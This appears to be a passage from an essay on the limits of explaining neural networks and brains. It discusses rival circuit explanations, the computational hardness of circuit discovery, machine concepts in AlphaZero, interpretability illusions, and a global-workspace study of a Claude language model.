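The sentence about the keys has nine words, which can be grouped in 1,430 ways, so picking the right grouping takes about 10.5 bits. The total for the 111 sentences is the information needed to choose their groupings, not the length of a grammar that would also group new sentences, label the phrases and get the verbs right. *The Cambridge Grammar of the English Language* has more than 1,800 pages. Much of that space goes to examples and to the behaviour of particular words, but a usable description of English syntax is surely much longer than 697 bits.

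But even if the table's estimate for syntax were a thousand times too low, word meanings would still take up far more room. This difference also helps explain why linguists could write compact grammars. They kept the general rules short by leaving exceptions to the dictionary, which has to list "went" and the oddities of "donate" anyway. The English past tense likewise has one rule that speakers can apply to new verbs like "google" and a list of exceptions they have to learn verb by verb.

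Nobody has a comparably short theory of what words mean. Mollica and Piantadosi wrote in 2019 that there was no viable account of how people represent or learn word meanings. Language models have since learned usable meanings for tens of thousands of words from text, but not in a compact form. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct starts with a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token. At 16 bits per number, that is 65,536 bits, more than 200 times what Mollica and Piantadosi allow for the meaning of a word.

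## Rival explanations, hard searches and missing concepts

Anybody can download those vectors, along with the rest of Llama, and run any experiment they like on them, but researchers could still fail to explain the model. Several explanations might pass the same tests, the search for a good one might take longer than anyone can wait, or people might lack the concepts to state it.

### Several explanations that pass the same tests

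Researchers usually accept an explanation of a network if it reproduces the network's behaviour and correctly predicts what happens when they intervene. If two incompatible explanations pass both tests, passing doesn't show that either is right.

In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues looked for such cases in networks small enough that they could check every candidate. They trained the networks on logical functions such as XOR, which gives 1 only if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Some interpretability researchers isolate a circuit that reproduces a behaviour, then ask what its parts do. In a network trained on XOR, Méloux and colleagues found dozens of circuits that got every answer right, and a typical one could be read as a combination of logical steps in hundreds of ways. Other researchers start with a candidate algorithm and look for a place in the network that responds to interventions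 as the algorithm would. When the team tried this approach, several algorithms fitted perfectly, and a single algorithm could fit in several places.

An invented network with four neurons shows how this can happen. Each neuron switches on in certain cases and pushes the output up or down:

| Neuron | Switches on when | Push |
|---|---|---|
| P | at least one input is 1 | +1 |
| Q | both inputs are 1 | −1 |
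| R | only the first input is 1 | +1 |
| S | only the second input is 1 | +1 |

The network outputs 1 if the pushes add up to more than 0.5. They add up to 2 when exactly one input is 1, and to 0 otherwise, so the network computes XOR. There are 16 ways to keep some of these neurons and silence the rest, and six of them still compute XOR. Two of the six use only two neurons, so choosing the smallest circuit would not decide between them. P and Q compute "at least one, but not both", and R and S compute "only the first, or only the second".

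Experiments on the whole network are more informative. Silencing P, R or S alone changes none of the answers, but silencing Q makes the network answer 1 when both inputs are 1. A researcher who had settled on R and S as the explanation would not expect that. The best explanation is that the network computes XOR in two ways and adds the results, which takes one sentence to say. Each of the rivals was true of part of the network, and the mistake would have been to take either for the whole. (The crab's stomach rhythm is a different case, because there the alternative circuits belong to different animals.)

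Other rival explanations come from how people interpret the activations. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when neither input is 1, 0.4 when one is, and 1 when both are. The neuron computes "or" if a researcher counts 0.4 as on, and "and" if the researcher counts it as off. This ambiguity comes from insisting on a logical operation. The description "the activation roughly tracks how many inputs are 1" fits all three values and needs no cut-off.

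### A map that can fit any algorithm

Researchers who start from an algorithm need a way to locate its variables in the network. Since a variable may be spread over many neurons, they first apply a map $\phi$ that mixes the activations, then let some entries of the result stand for the variable. To test the match, they run the network on two inputs, which gives activations $h$ and $h'$, and transplant the variable from one run into the other:

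$$h_{\text{new}} = \phi^{-1}\big(\text{swap}(\phi(h), \phi(h'))\big)$$

Here "swap" replaces only the entries that stand for the variable, and $\phi^{-1}$ turns the result back into ordinary activations. The network then finishes its calculation. The score is the share of cases in which its answer matches the algorithm's after the same swap.

Most researchers allow only linear maps, which scale and add activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs the task.

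One assumption is that each layer's activations determine the input exactly, which seems to be nearly true in practice. The map can therefore work out the input from the activations, calculate the value of the algorithm's variable, and write that value into the chosen entries. After the swap, the reverse map only has to find activations that lead the network to the desired answer. Because the map itself carries out the algorithm, a perfect score is not evidence of how the network does the task.

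The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, but the experiments also found matches in networks that couldn't. In one task, a sentence introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and stops just before naming the person Kristi gave something to, so the right next word is "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. Sutter and colleagues tried to match this algorithm to Pythia language models of several sizes. With a complicated map, they scored 100 per cent on models whose weights were still random. They could also match the algorithm to the two smallest trained models, although these never learned the task.

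One way to rule out such matches is to require that the map also work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues fitted the map on one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, the score was low. If the map had captured how the model itself records the order, it should also have worked for a new pair of names. This test is easy to run, and it would be reasonable to expect it of any claim that a network implements an algorithm.

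Simplicity is another. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model, and during training their score rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy. That suggests they were detecting something the model had learned. But even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may have learned part of the task too. A linear map can also be large. The model with 410 million weights has 1,024 activations per token in each layer, and a rotation of 1,024 numbers has 523,776 adjustable values.

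A fair comparison would therefore count the map as part of the explanation:

$$L(\text{algorithm}) + L(\text{map}) + L(\text{errors})$$

where $L$ is the length in bits. An algorithm that fits only with the help of an enormous map then loses to a slightly less accurate one with a small map. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov used a related measure in 2020 for probes, the simple models that researchers train to read information out of activations. Sutter and colleagues doubt that anyone has found a principled way to trade accuracy against complexity, and they point out that the earlier debate about probes never reached one. They are right that restricting researchers to linear maps assumes an answer to the question of how networks store information. Some features do seem to be stored in other ways, and a linear map would miss them.

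Having several explanations isn't always a problem. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic standard, on which an explanation only has to predict the network's behaviour and help people change it. Any number of explanations could meet this standard at once. Two accounts of a network may also describe it at different levels of detail, as a biologist can describe both a heart and its cells. Such accounts probably don't conflict if they agree about the result of every possible intervention. When two accounts predict different results for an intervention, researchers can test it to decide between them, as they did to tell the clock and pizza algorithms apart. Having several explanations becomes a problem when people run only the experiments on which the explanations agree, then rely on one of them in a new situation. For example, an engineer who deleted Q from the XOR network because only R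 and S seemed to matter would break the network.

### Searches that take too long

Méloux and colleagues could list every circuit only because their networks were tiny. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how the computation needed to find a circuit grows with the size of the network. They prove that the search is intractable for many kinds of circuit.

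Computer scientists call a problem intractable if no method can solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. The number of tests needed to check every pair of neurons grows roughly as the square of the number of neurons, from 1,225 tests for 50 neurons to 4,950 for 100. Testing every subset takes exponentially more tests as neurons are added, about $10^{15}$ for 50 neurons and $10^{30}$ for 100. The proofs here show that a fast method for finding the circuits would also provide a fast way to solve NP-complete problems, a large family for which nobody has found a fast method. Nearly all computer scientists believe none exists.

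Adolfi and colleagues define a sufficient circuit as a set of neurons that reproduces a behaviour while all the others are silent. The whole network is always a sufficient circuit, so people look for a small one. Finding out whether a small one exists is intractable even when the circuit has to match the network on only a single input. It is harder when the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, because even checking a proposed circuit may take too long. Counting the sufficient circuits is also intractable, so in general nobody can find out how many rivals an explanation has.

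Looking only for small circuits doesn't help much. There are about $4 \times 10^{35}$ ways to choose 20 neurons from the 512 in the network that learned to add modulo 113. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about a billion times the age of the universe. A cleverer method would skip most of the candidates, but the proofs imply that no method avoids this kind of growth in search time on every network. The problem remains hard even for shallow networks, and for several kinds of approximation, such as always finding a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest.

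An obvious shortcut is to try removing the neurons one at a time and discard each one that makes no difference. In the XOR network above, trying them in the order Q, P, R, S would mean keeping Q, discarding P, and then keeping R and S. That leaves three neurons when two would be enough, because Q mattered only while P was there. A second pass would fix this, but two neurons can also cancel each other out exactly, so that silencing either one alone makes the answer wrong but silencing both does not. No pass that removes one neuron at a time will find such a pair.

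### What remains easy

Adolfi and colleagues also identify some fast searches. For example, a computer only has to check each neuron in turn to find those that are strongly active on every example of a concept and weakly active on every example of something else. This fits the field's recent history, in which researchers have named neurons much faster than they have explained how the neurons work together.

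Another fast search finds a quasi-minimal circuit, which is a sufficient circuit containing at least one neuron known to be essential to it, though it may contain many that aren't. To find one, researchers can put the neurons in any order and silence more and more of them. If the network gives the right output at the start and the wrong one when every neuron is silent, then at some point silencing one more neuron must make the output wrong. Repeatedly testing the midpoint of the remaining range finds such a point among 512 neurons in nine tests. The resulting circuit could still include 300 neurons that do nothing useful.

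Adolfi and colleagues think popular automatic tools find roughly quasi-minimal circuits. One such tool removes parts of a network one at a time if the effect on behaviour is small enough. It runs quickly, so it almost certainly isn't solving the intractable problem, but it may be good at finding quasi-minimal circuits. That would explain why its circuits often contain superfluous parts, and why results vary with the task and settings.

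*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) offers a partial solution, with methods that find circuits and prove that they are locally minimal, meaning that removing any single part breaks the circuit. This is a stronger guarantee than showing that one neuron is essential, but a circuit can still contain pairs of parts that cancel out and could be removed together.

The same difficulties apply to brains. In *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) prove that even if neuroscientists overcame many of their practical obstacles, they would still face a hard search with no good approximation. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) studies models of biological circuits in which researchers can silence any set of neurons. Finding the smallest set that preserves a behaviour is again intractable, and belongs to a class of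 problems that most computer scientists believe is harder than the NP-complete ones. So a perfect connectome and full control of every cell wouldn't guarantee that researchers could find the part of the circuit that matters.

### Whether hard cases are typical

These are all worst-case results. They show that any fast method fails on some networks, but not that it fails on trained ones. To prove such a result, a mathematician typically translates a difficult logical puzzle into a network, choosing every weight for the purpose, and training might never produce a network like that.

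The satisfiability problem gives some reason for optimism. The task is to decide whether any choice of true and false values for the variables in a long logical formula makes the formula true. This is NP-complete, yet engineers routinely solve large cases when checking chips and software, because practical formulas have structure that programs can exploit. Adolfi and colleagues prove that researchers can translate the search for a circuit that works on a single input into this problem and use the same programs. They can't do this for a circuit that has to work on every input.

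Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, makes a related objection to a different proof, about learning human-like intelligence from data. Guerzhoy argues that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data, and that anyone repairing it would have to account for the biases of particular learning systems. Those who worry about circuits similarly need to show that training leads to networks of the difficult kind.

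Adolfi and colleagues accept that real networks might have structure that makes circuits easier to find, but they think the evidence so far is against it, because automatic tools often disagree and produce unfaithful circuits. That evidence is weak, because poor tools would also disagree on networks whose circuits were easy to find.

The theorems rule out a fast method that finds the smallest circuit in every network, but people can explain a network without one. Nanda and colleagues worked out how a network does modular addition by noticing periodic patterns in its weights, thinking of trigonometry and testing that idea. They didn't have to search through subsets of its 512 neurons. A good guess can replace an enormous search, provided that somebody has the concepts to make it.

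### Distinctions without a word

A short explanation needs names for the things it mentions. If a network relies on a distinction that people have no word for, it may be impossible to explain it both briefly and faithfully in existing words. Using the nearest word makes the explanation less faithful, while spelling out the distinction each time makes it longer.

AlphaZero is a good place to look for such distinctions because it learned chess without seeing a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* nevertheless found that researchers could decode many human chess concepts from its activations. But AlphaZero plays better than any person, so its activations may also encode things that chess players don't know.

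Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to find some of these things and teach them to people. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose in a position with a worse one it had considered, and looked for a direction $v$ in its activations that separated the two:

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z^+_t \ge v \cdot z^-_t \ \text{ for every move } t$$

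Here $z^+_t$ and $z^-_t$ are the activations after $t$ moves of the better and the worse line, and the minimisation favours directions that involve few neurons. The researchers kept a direction only if it seemed new to human chess and a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from example positions.

Four grandmasters then chose moves in positions that illustrated the concepts, saw what AlphaZero would have played there, and chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often in the new positions than in the first set, by 6 to 42 percentage points, although one concept did not transfer.

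Each player saw about a dozen positions per phase, so the smallest gain amounts to about one extra position and the largest to about five. Some of the gain could come from players getting used to AlphaZero's style. A control group of grandmasters who studied equally strong moves unrelated to the concepts would show how much. The result is still encouraging, because these players had little left to learn from other people.

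### Whether people can learn every concept

In the journal version of this study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) say their method finds "novel yet teachable concepts". Because the method selects for teachability, the study can't show how common teachable concepts are in AlphaZero, or that people could learn everything AlphaZero has learned.

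Being able to teach a concept is also different from being able to put it into words. The grandmasters learned from examples, and a player can learn to find the right moves that way without being able to say what they have in common. By de Regt's standard, a player who can foresee roughly how such a position will develop has some understanding of it, but other people can't get that understanding from a book. A concept that nobody picks up in an afternoon might still be learnable in a year. Most people couldn't learn what a derivative is from a dozen examples either.

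Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that people want to teach machines. They argue that a good new word is general enough to be useful in many contexts and specific enough to convey something precise. A new word can also shorten an explanation if it is used often enough. For example, if defining a 10-character word takes 500 characters and each use replaces a 60-character phrase, the explanation is shorter from the eleventh use onward.

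Their demonstrations involve a new word that controls the length of a language model's answers and another that makes its answers more varied. They add each word by training only a new vector for it, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. This shows that a model can learn a new word from people. But people already understand length and variety, so it doesn't show that people can learn a concept only the model had. The chess study is better evidence for that, even though its concepts have no names.

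### A neuron whose meaning depends on the dataset

People can also be too quick to name something. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, took a neuron from the last layer of the language model BERT and read the sentences that activated it most. These sentences had an obvious theme. When the researchers used a different dataset, the sentences that most activated the same neuron seemed to have a different theme.

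Both themes can look convincing. Suppose a neuron's activation is the sum of two scores, one for how much a sentence is about music and one for how much it is about dates. In a collection of articles about battles, the sentences that activate it most will all be full of dates. In a collection of song reviews, they will all be about music. Each list is consistent, so a reader who saw only one would have no reason to suspect the other theme. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the narrow range of possible sentences that any ordinary collection of text covers. They recommend testing on several datasets.

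Interventions can mislead people too. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned that researchers can change a model's output through a route that the model doesn't normally use. For example, a network might copy a number $x$ to its output through neuron C. Neuron A also holds $x$, but the network doesn't use it. Neuron B is always 0 in normal use, but the network would add twice any other value to the output. A researcher suspects that the sum of A and B carries $x$, and transplants that sum from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$. Raising the sum from 1 to 5 by changing both neurons equally adds 2 to each. The output is then $1 + 2 \times 2 = 5$, as the researcher predicted, although neither A nor B affects the output in normal use.

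Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the technical definition of an illusion also counts explanations that seem reasonable as illusions, and that the illusions found in practice come from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their method. Even if they are right about the definition, the example is a good reason to check whether a neuron is ever active in normal use before drawing conclusions from switching it on.

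Researchers now take more precautions than they did in 2021. Tigges and colleagues checked their descriptions on newly written text. Others run their methods on random networks as a control, as Heap and colleagues did with sparse autoencoders. In a stricter test, one group would describe a neuron based on how it responds to, for example, news articles. Another group would then check the description on computer code, legal contracts and poetry, including passages chosen to prove it wrong.

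## Whether neuroscience and machine learning face the same gap

Neuroscientists can make the same mistake when they name a cell after the pictures they happened to show it, as the Jennifer Aniston cell illustrates. Because of parallels like this, it is tempting to say that neuroscience and interpretability research have the same problem. The argument would run roughly as follows:

1. Brains and trained networks are both large, both learn, and both spread information over many parts.
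2. Researchers study them with the same methods.
3. So neuroscientists and interpretability researchers will run into the same limit.

Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, accept something close to the two premises but draw the more hopeful conclusion that the fields should exchange tools. They also argue that brains will be harder to understand than artificial networks, which nobody fully understands despite having complete access to them and despite their simpler parts.

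The argument for a common limit assumes that brains and trained networks are hard to explain because they are large, learned what they do, and spread their computations over many neurons. Learning and spreading don't seem to be enough to make a system hard to explain. The network that adds modulo 113 learned its method and spreads it over 512 neurons, yet people can explain it. They aren't necessary either, since the standard methods failed to explain the 6502 chip, which learned nothing. The remaining possible causes are size and everything else that differs between a brain and a network.

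### Nine differences

In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah, who studies artificial networks, listed reasons his job is easier than a neuroscientist's. The table below combines his list with the comparison by Barrett and colleagues and adds a few rows. The last column shows what each difference mainly affects: whether an explanation exists, whether people can find it, or whether they can understand it.

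| | Brains | Trained networks | Mainly affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to every part | Recordings of some cells, and wiring maps without reliable strengths | Every activation and weight | Discovery |
| Exact repetition | The animal tires, learns and eventually dies | The same input gives the same activations | Discovery |
| Free intervention | Slow and limited, with ethical costs | Any neuron or weight, at once | Discovery |
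| Noise | Responses vary from trial to trial | None unless engineers add it | Discovery |
| Learning rule and data | Rule in dispute, most experience unrecorded | Known to the developers, and public for Olmo 3 | Discovery |
| Number of parts | 302 neurons in the worm, about 86 billion in a person | 512 neurons in the addition network, 1.6 million in Qwen3-32B | Existence, discovery and grasp |
| Variation between individuals | Every brain is different | Exact copies, though retraining gives a different network | Discovery, and existence if one explanation must cover all individuals |
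| Pressure towards efficiency or modularity | Energy and space are costly | Weak unless engineers add it | Existence |
| Speed of change | Synapses change over a lifetime, species very slowly | Weights stay fixed, but developers keep releasing new models | Discovery |

Networks have the advantage in most of the rows that affect discovery, and it can be large. An experimenter can measure an artificial neuron's response to a picture exactly by showing it once, but a nerve cell's response varies, so it has to be averaged over many showings. If a cell fires ten spikes on average for a certain picture, with a standard deviation of three, measuring that average with a standard error of 0.3 spikes takes 100 showings. For the 5,760 pictures in the 2014 macaque study, that would take 16 hours at ten pictures a second.

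Olah thinks one of the hardest tasks is telling whether a neuron detects a dog's head or just something that comes with one, such as an ear or a patch of fur. On a network, researchers can start with random noise and repeatedly change the picture $x$ so that the neuron's activation $a$ rises:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\, \nabla_x a(x)$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of each change. Everything in the final picture is there because it excited the neuron, apart from the effects of rules that researchers add to keep the picture natural. Nobody can calculate $\nabla_x a$ for a living cell, so some neuroscientists substitute a network that predicts the cell's responses. Olah doubts that this is as good, because the picture may include things that excite the network but make no difference to the cell.

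Everybody who studies the same artificial network can study the same neurons. Olah and his colleagues all knew neuron 4c:447 of InceptionV1 as a car detector and could build on each other's findings. In 2021 Cammarata and others wrote a large piece of a network by hand and spliced it into the original, which is a very strict test of an explanation. But such access doesn't guarantee a correct reading. If Cammarata is right about neuron 4e:55 in the same network, people misread it for years.

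The number of parts affects all three questions. Olah estimates that the first visual area of the human cortex has about 150 million neurons, while the early layers of InceptionV1 have only about 1,000 distinct neurons, because the network applies the same weights across the image. At five minutes each, a person could look at all 1,000 in about two working weeks, but 150 million would take more than 6,000 years. This comparison overstates the difficulty of studying brains a little, because many cells in visual cortex probably do much the same job for different parts of the visual field. The researchers who modelled the fly's motion detectors made a lot of progress by assuming that cells of one type behave alike.

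Pressure to save energy may make brains easier to explain. *The case for radical optimism about interpretability*, a post on LessWrong, points out that long or widespread computations use more of a brain's energy, which favours keeping them in one place. Regions of the brain also specialise to some extent, so a researcher has a rough idea of what a cell probably does before recording from it. If this pressure produces modules, a brain could have a shorter explanation than a network with the same number of parts. That weakens the inference by Barrett and colleagues that brains must be harder to explain. The fly's compass is much easier to explain than most of what Llama does, although biological neurons are more complicated than artificial ones. Nobody knows whether the parts of the human cortex that handle language or planning will also be easier to explain.

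### Borrowed tools

Researchers in the two fields share many methods, mostly because interpretability researchers borrowed them from neuroscientists. Ablation is the artificial version of a lesion. Barrett, Morcos and two colleagues silenced neurons in image-recognition networks and found little relation between the damage and how strongly each neuron preferred one class of picture. Another group then looked at the class that suffered most from each loss and found a correlation of about 0.22 in magnitude, so a neuron's preference accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in damage. Neuroscientists have reason to take this result seriously because they long concentrated on cells with clear preferences. However, the test removes neurons one at a time, so it can miss the importance of a neuron that has a backup.

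Neuroscientists also developed pattern decoding. In 2001 James Haxby and colleagues scanned people who were looking at faces, houses, cats, chairs and other things. They could tell what a person was looking at from the pattern of activity across a region of the brain, even after excluding the areas that responded most to that category. In 2016 Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio proposed linear probes, which similarly decode information from the activations of artificial networks. In both cases the system may never use the information that researchers decode, but they can test this more easily in an artificial network by changing its activations, which they can do the same afternoon.

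Representational similarity analysis gets round the problem that two systems have no matching neurons. For every pair of pictures $i$ and $j$, researchers calculate how differently one system responds to them:

$$D_{ij} = 1 - \mathrm{corr}(r_i, r_j)$$

Here $r_i$ lists the responses of all the neurons to picture $i$. Researchers do the same for the other system and compare the two tables. If a cat and a dog produce similar responses in both systems, and a chair produces a different one, the tables agree even though the neurons in one system don't correspond to those in the other. In 2008 Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues compared people with monkeys in this way, using 92 pictures, or 4,186 pairs, and found a similar division between living and lifeless things in both species. As with linear maps, two tables can agree for different reasons. For example, a system that relies on texture and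 one that relies on shape will both respond similarly to the cat and the dog.

Sparse autoencoders descend from the work of Olshausen and Field, but sparse coding plays a different role in them. Olshausen and Field proposed that the brain itself represents scenes sparsely, and they could compare the striped patches their model learned with real cells. In a sparse autoencoder, researchers impose sparsity on a second network, so finding sparse features there tells them much less about how the original network works.

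Some borrowed methods become more convincing when researchers add an intervention. Dimensionality reduction found tidy but uninformative patterns in the chip. Barrett and colleagues describe a better test, which Patrick Sadtler and colleagues published in 2014. Monkeys moved a cursor through a device that read their brain activity, and the researchers then changed how the device translated activity into movement. The monkeys adapted when the new translation called for combinations of activity that they already produced, but not when it called for new ones. This suggests that the low-dimensional pattern limited what the monkeys could learn, at least over the course of the experiment.

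Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, prefers to compare understanding a network to reverse engineering a compiled program, where the weights are the program and the architecture is the machine that runs it. The comparison fits in that interpretability researchers have complete access to the network. But engineers can often reconstruct a compiled program because somebody first wrote it in a form that people can read, whereas a trained network, like a brain, was never written that way.

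Using the same methods therefore gives the two fields the same limits, but those limits don't show that the systems can't be explained. The chip can be explained in a textbook, even though lesion studies miss that explanation. A limit common to brains and networks would have to come from the systems themselves, which would be more plausible if the two turned out to be organised alike.

### A global workspace in a language model

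In 1988 Bernard Baars proposed that the brain consists largely of specialised processors that work separately and unconsciously. In his theory, people become conscious of information when it enters a workspace that all the processors can read. For example, a man cooking dinner doesn't notice how he keeps his balance, but he can report his plan to buy eggs, change it and reason from it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5.

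They started with what the model is ready to put into words. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated how a small change to the vector at one token would change the final-layer vectors at that token and later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the vector at token $t$, and the averaging removes effects that occur only in one context. Gurnee and colleagues multiply a vector by $J_\ell$, then convert the result into token scores as the model does at its last layer. This gives a ranked list of words that the vector makes the model more likely to say, now or later. They call this method the Jacobian lens. It assigns one direction to each token in the vocabulary. The J-space is their name for the activations that can be built from a few of these directions,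 usually 25 at most.

They then tested whether the model also reasons with these directions. One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Swaps like this in Sonnet 4.5 produced the predicted answer to 70 per cent of two-step questions.

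A workspace should also make the same information available for many purposes. Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China" in the same way for every question, and the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

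One test used a passage in Spanish. After the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model said that the passage was in French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for "hello" in its language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The lens showed "Spanish" in both kinds of task, so a probe would have found the information each time, even though the model used it only for reporting and reasoning. Suppressing the strongest J-space directions also affected some tasks much more than others. At the highest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, but the model did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions and on judging whether a text was positive or negative.

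For a typical concept, the J-space contained only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation in the model's activations. Swapping that part brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping all the rest. This difference is partly to be expected, because the researchers had chosen the J-space for its influence on words. The result for unspoken steps such as "spider" is better evidence. Swapping the J-space part of these steps changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the rest changed it in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space.

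### What the analogy leaves open

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neural version of global workspace theory, call the finding a landmark in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) but list several differences. The human workspace holds very few items, perhaps three or four, and information enters it suddenly and competitively, a process they call ignition. About 25 J-space directions can be active at once, though many are near-synonyms. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the lens showed only about six of them at a time, and one or two in any single layer.

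Gurnee and colleagues looked for ignition by feeding the model a blend of two countries:

$$e = (1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\, e_A$$

where $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the vectors for the two names. In the early layers, the activations changed smoothly as $\alpha$ went from 0 to 1. From a little over a third of the way through the model, they stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. This resembles ignition, but Dehaene and Naccache don't regard it as a full demonstration. Holding an extra concept in mind made the model only moderately worse at arithmetic, and it is still unclear whether its limits are like a person's.

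The mechanisms also differ. The theory predicts special workspace neurons with long fibres and signals that circulate between regions of the brain. The J-space uses the same neurons as everything else, and information passes through the layers in one direction, although each token the model produces becomes part of the input for the next. Claude also has no body, and a conversation doesn't change its weights.

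Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, accept that the study by Gurnee and colleagues provides strong evidence for a privileged set of representations that the model can report and reason with. They are less sure that these representations form a single stream, with shared mechanisms for entering it and for affecting the rest of the model. Directions that influence many later words may well influence many other things too, with each direction doing so by a different route. Traditional global workspace theory also requires specialised modules that receive the broadcast, and Gurnee and colleagues say they haven't shown any. These reservations seem right. "Workspace" is a reasonable name for what the J-space does, but it could lead readers to assume an architecture that nobody has found.

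None of this settles whether Claude has experiences. Butlin and colleagues remain highly uncertain, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position. Dehaene and Naccache expect the question to disappear once people understand in enough detail how conscious information is processed, whereas Levine would say that an account of what a workspace does doesn't explain why it should feel like anything.

Anthropic ran the study on its own models and invited these commentaries. Some of the tests came from discussions with Dehaene and Naccache, who know best what their own theory predicts. Neel Nanda's commentary includes an independent replication of some findings on an open-weight model, and the explainer *J-Space* reproduces a small example on another open model. Someone who favours a different theory of consciousness could usefully say in advance which of these results that theory doesn't predict.

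The study is encouraging for the sameness argument in one respect, because researchers used a theory of the brain to work out what to look for in a network, much as earlier theories of ring-shaped networks helped people studying the fly. But the two systems resemble each other mostly in what they do with information, so someone who knew exactly how Claude fills its J-space would still have to find out how a brain fills its workspace.

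### Whether different systems converge

Dehaene and Naccache suggest that a workspace may be a universal solution that brains and machines both arrive at because they need to reason flexibly. If different systems often converge like this, an explanation of one would also cover much of the others.

Barrett and colleagues review some early comparisons of trained networks. In 2016 Yixuan Li and colleagues trained the same kind of network from different random starts and found that groups of neurons in different networks represented overlapping information, even when individual neurons had no counterpart in the other networks. The next year Maithra Raghu and colleagues compared two architectures that had learned the same task and found that the early layers were similar but the late layers were not.

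In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which says that as models improve, even models of pictures and models of text come to represent the world in the same way. One of their tests used about 1,000 pictures with captions. For each picture, they listed the ten others that a vision model treats as most similar. They did the same for its caption using a language model, then counted how many picture-caption pairs were on both lists. The overlap was larger for better language models, but the highest was only about 16 per cent. Chance would give about 1 per cent, so the agreement is real, but most of the pairs on the two lists still differed. Huh and colleagues left open whether this agreement is strong or weak.

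Some of the apparent agreement may also come from the measurements. If a researcher shows 1,000 pictures to two networks with 4,096 neurons each, a weighted sum of one network's activations can match almost any 1,000 numbers exactly, even random ones, because there are more neurons than pictures. In 2026 Fabian Gröger and colleagues showed that common similarity scores rise with the width and depth of the networks. When they corrected the scores by comparing them with those for shuffled data, most of the overall convergence disappeared. The networks still tended to have the same items as close neighbours, but not the same distances between them.

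Zirui Chen and Michael Bonner reported in 2025 that the dimensions of a vision network that best match human brain scans are the ones it shares with many other networks. They could reduce each network to fewer than ten of these dimensions without making it much less similar to the brain. This is good evidence that networks and brains share a common core, but so few dimensions leave out much of what each network represents. Jenelle Feather and colleagues had earlier tested what else networks represent by constructing pictures and sounds that produced nearly the same responses in a network's late layers as natural ones. People usually couldn't recognise them, and often other networks couldn't either. Each network had therefore become insensitive to differences that affect recognition in people and often in other networks.

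Different algorithms can also use similar representations. The clock and pizza networks both place numbers on a circle, but they add them in different ways. Convergence might therefore let researchers describe many systems in the same terms, though they might still have to work out each system's steps separately.

### Where linguistics fits

Linguists start from behaviour rather than mechanism. Their data are what people say and which sentences they accept. A linguist can ask people about any sentence, even one that nobody has ever said, much as Olah can show a network any picture, but can't inspect or alter whatever produces the answer. Chomsky published his early grammars long before anyone could watch a healthy brain process a sentence, so linguists had to separate competence from performance using only behavioural evidence.

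Linguists have a short description of part of the behaviour but don't know how it relates to the mechanism. Interpretability researchers have every detail of the mechanism, the equivalent of a complete connectome with signal strengths, but usually lack the short description. Neuroscientists often have only some of each. A complete connectome with signal strengths would help them a great deal, but linguists couldn't determine a speaker's grammar from it alone.

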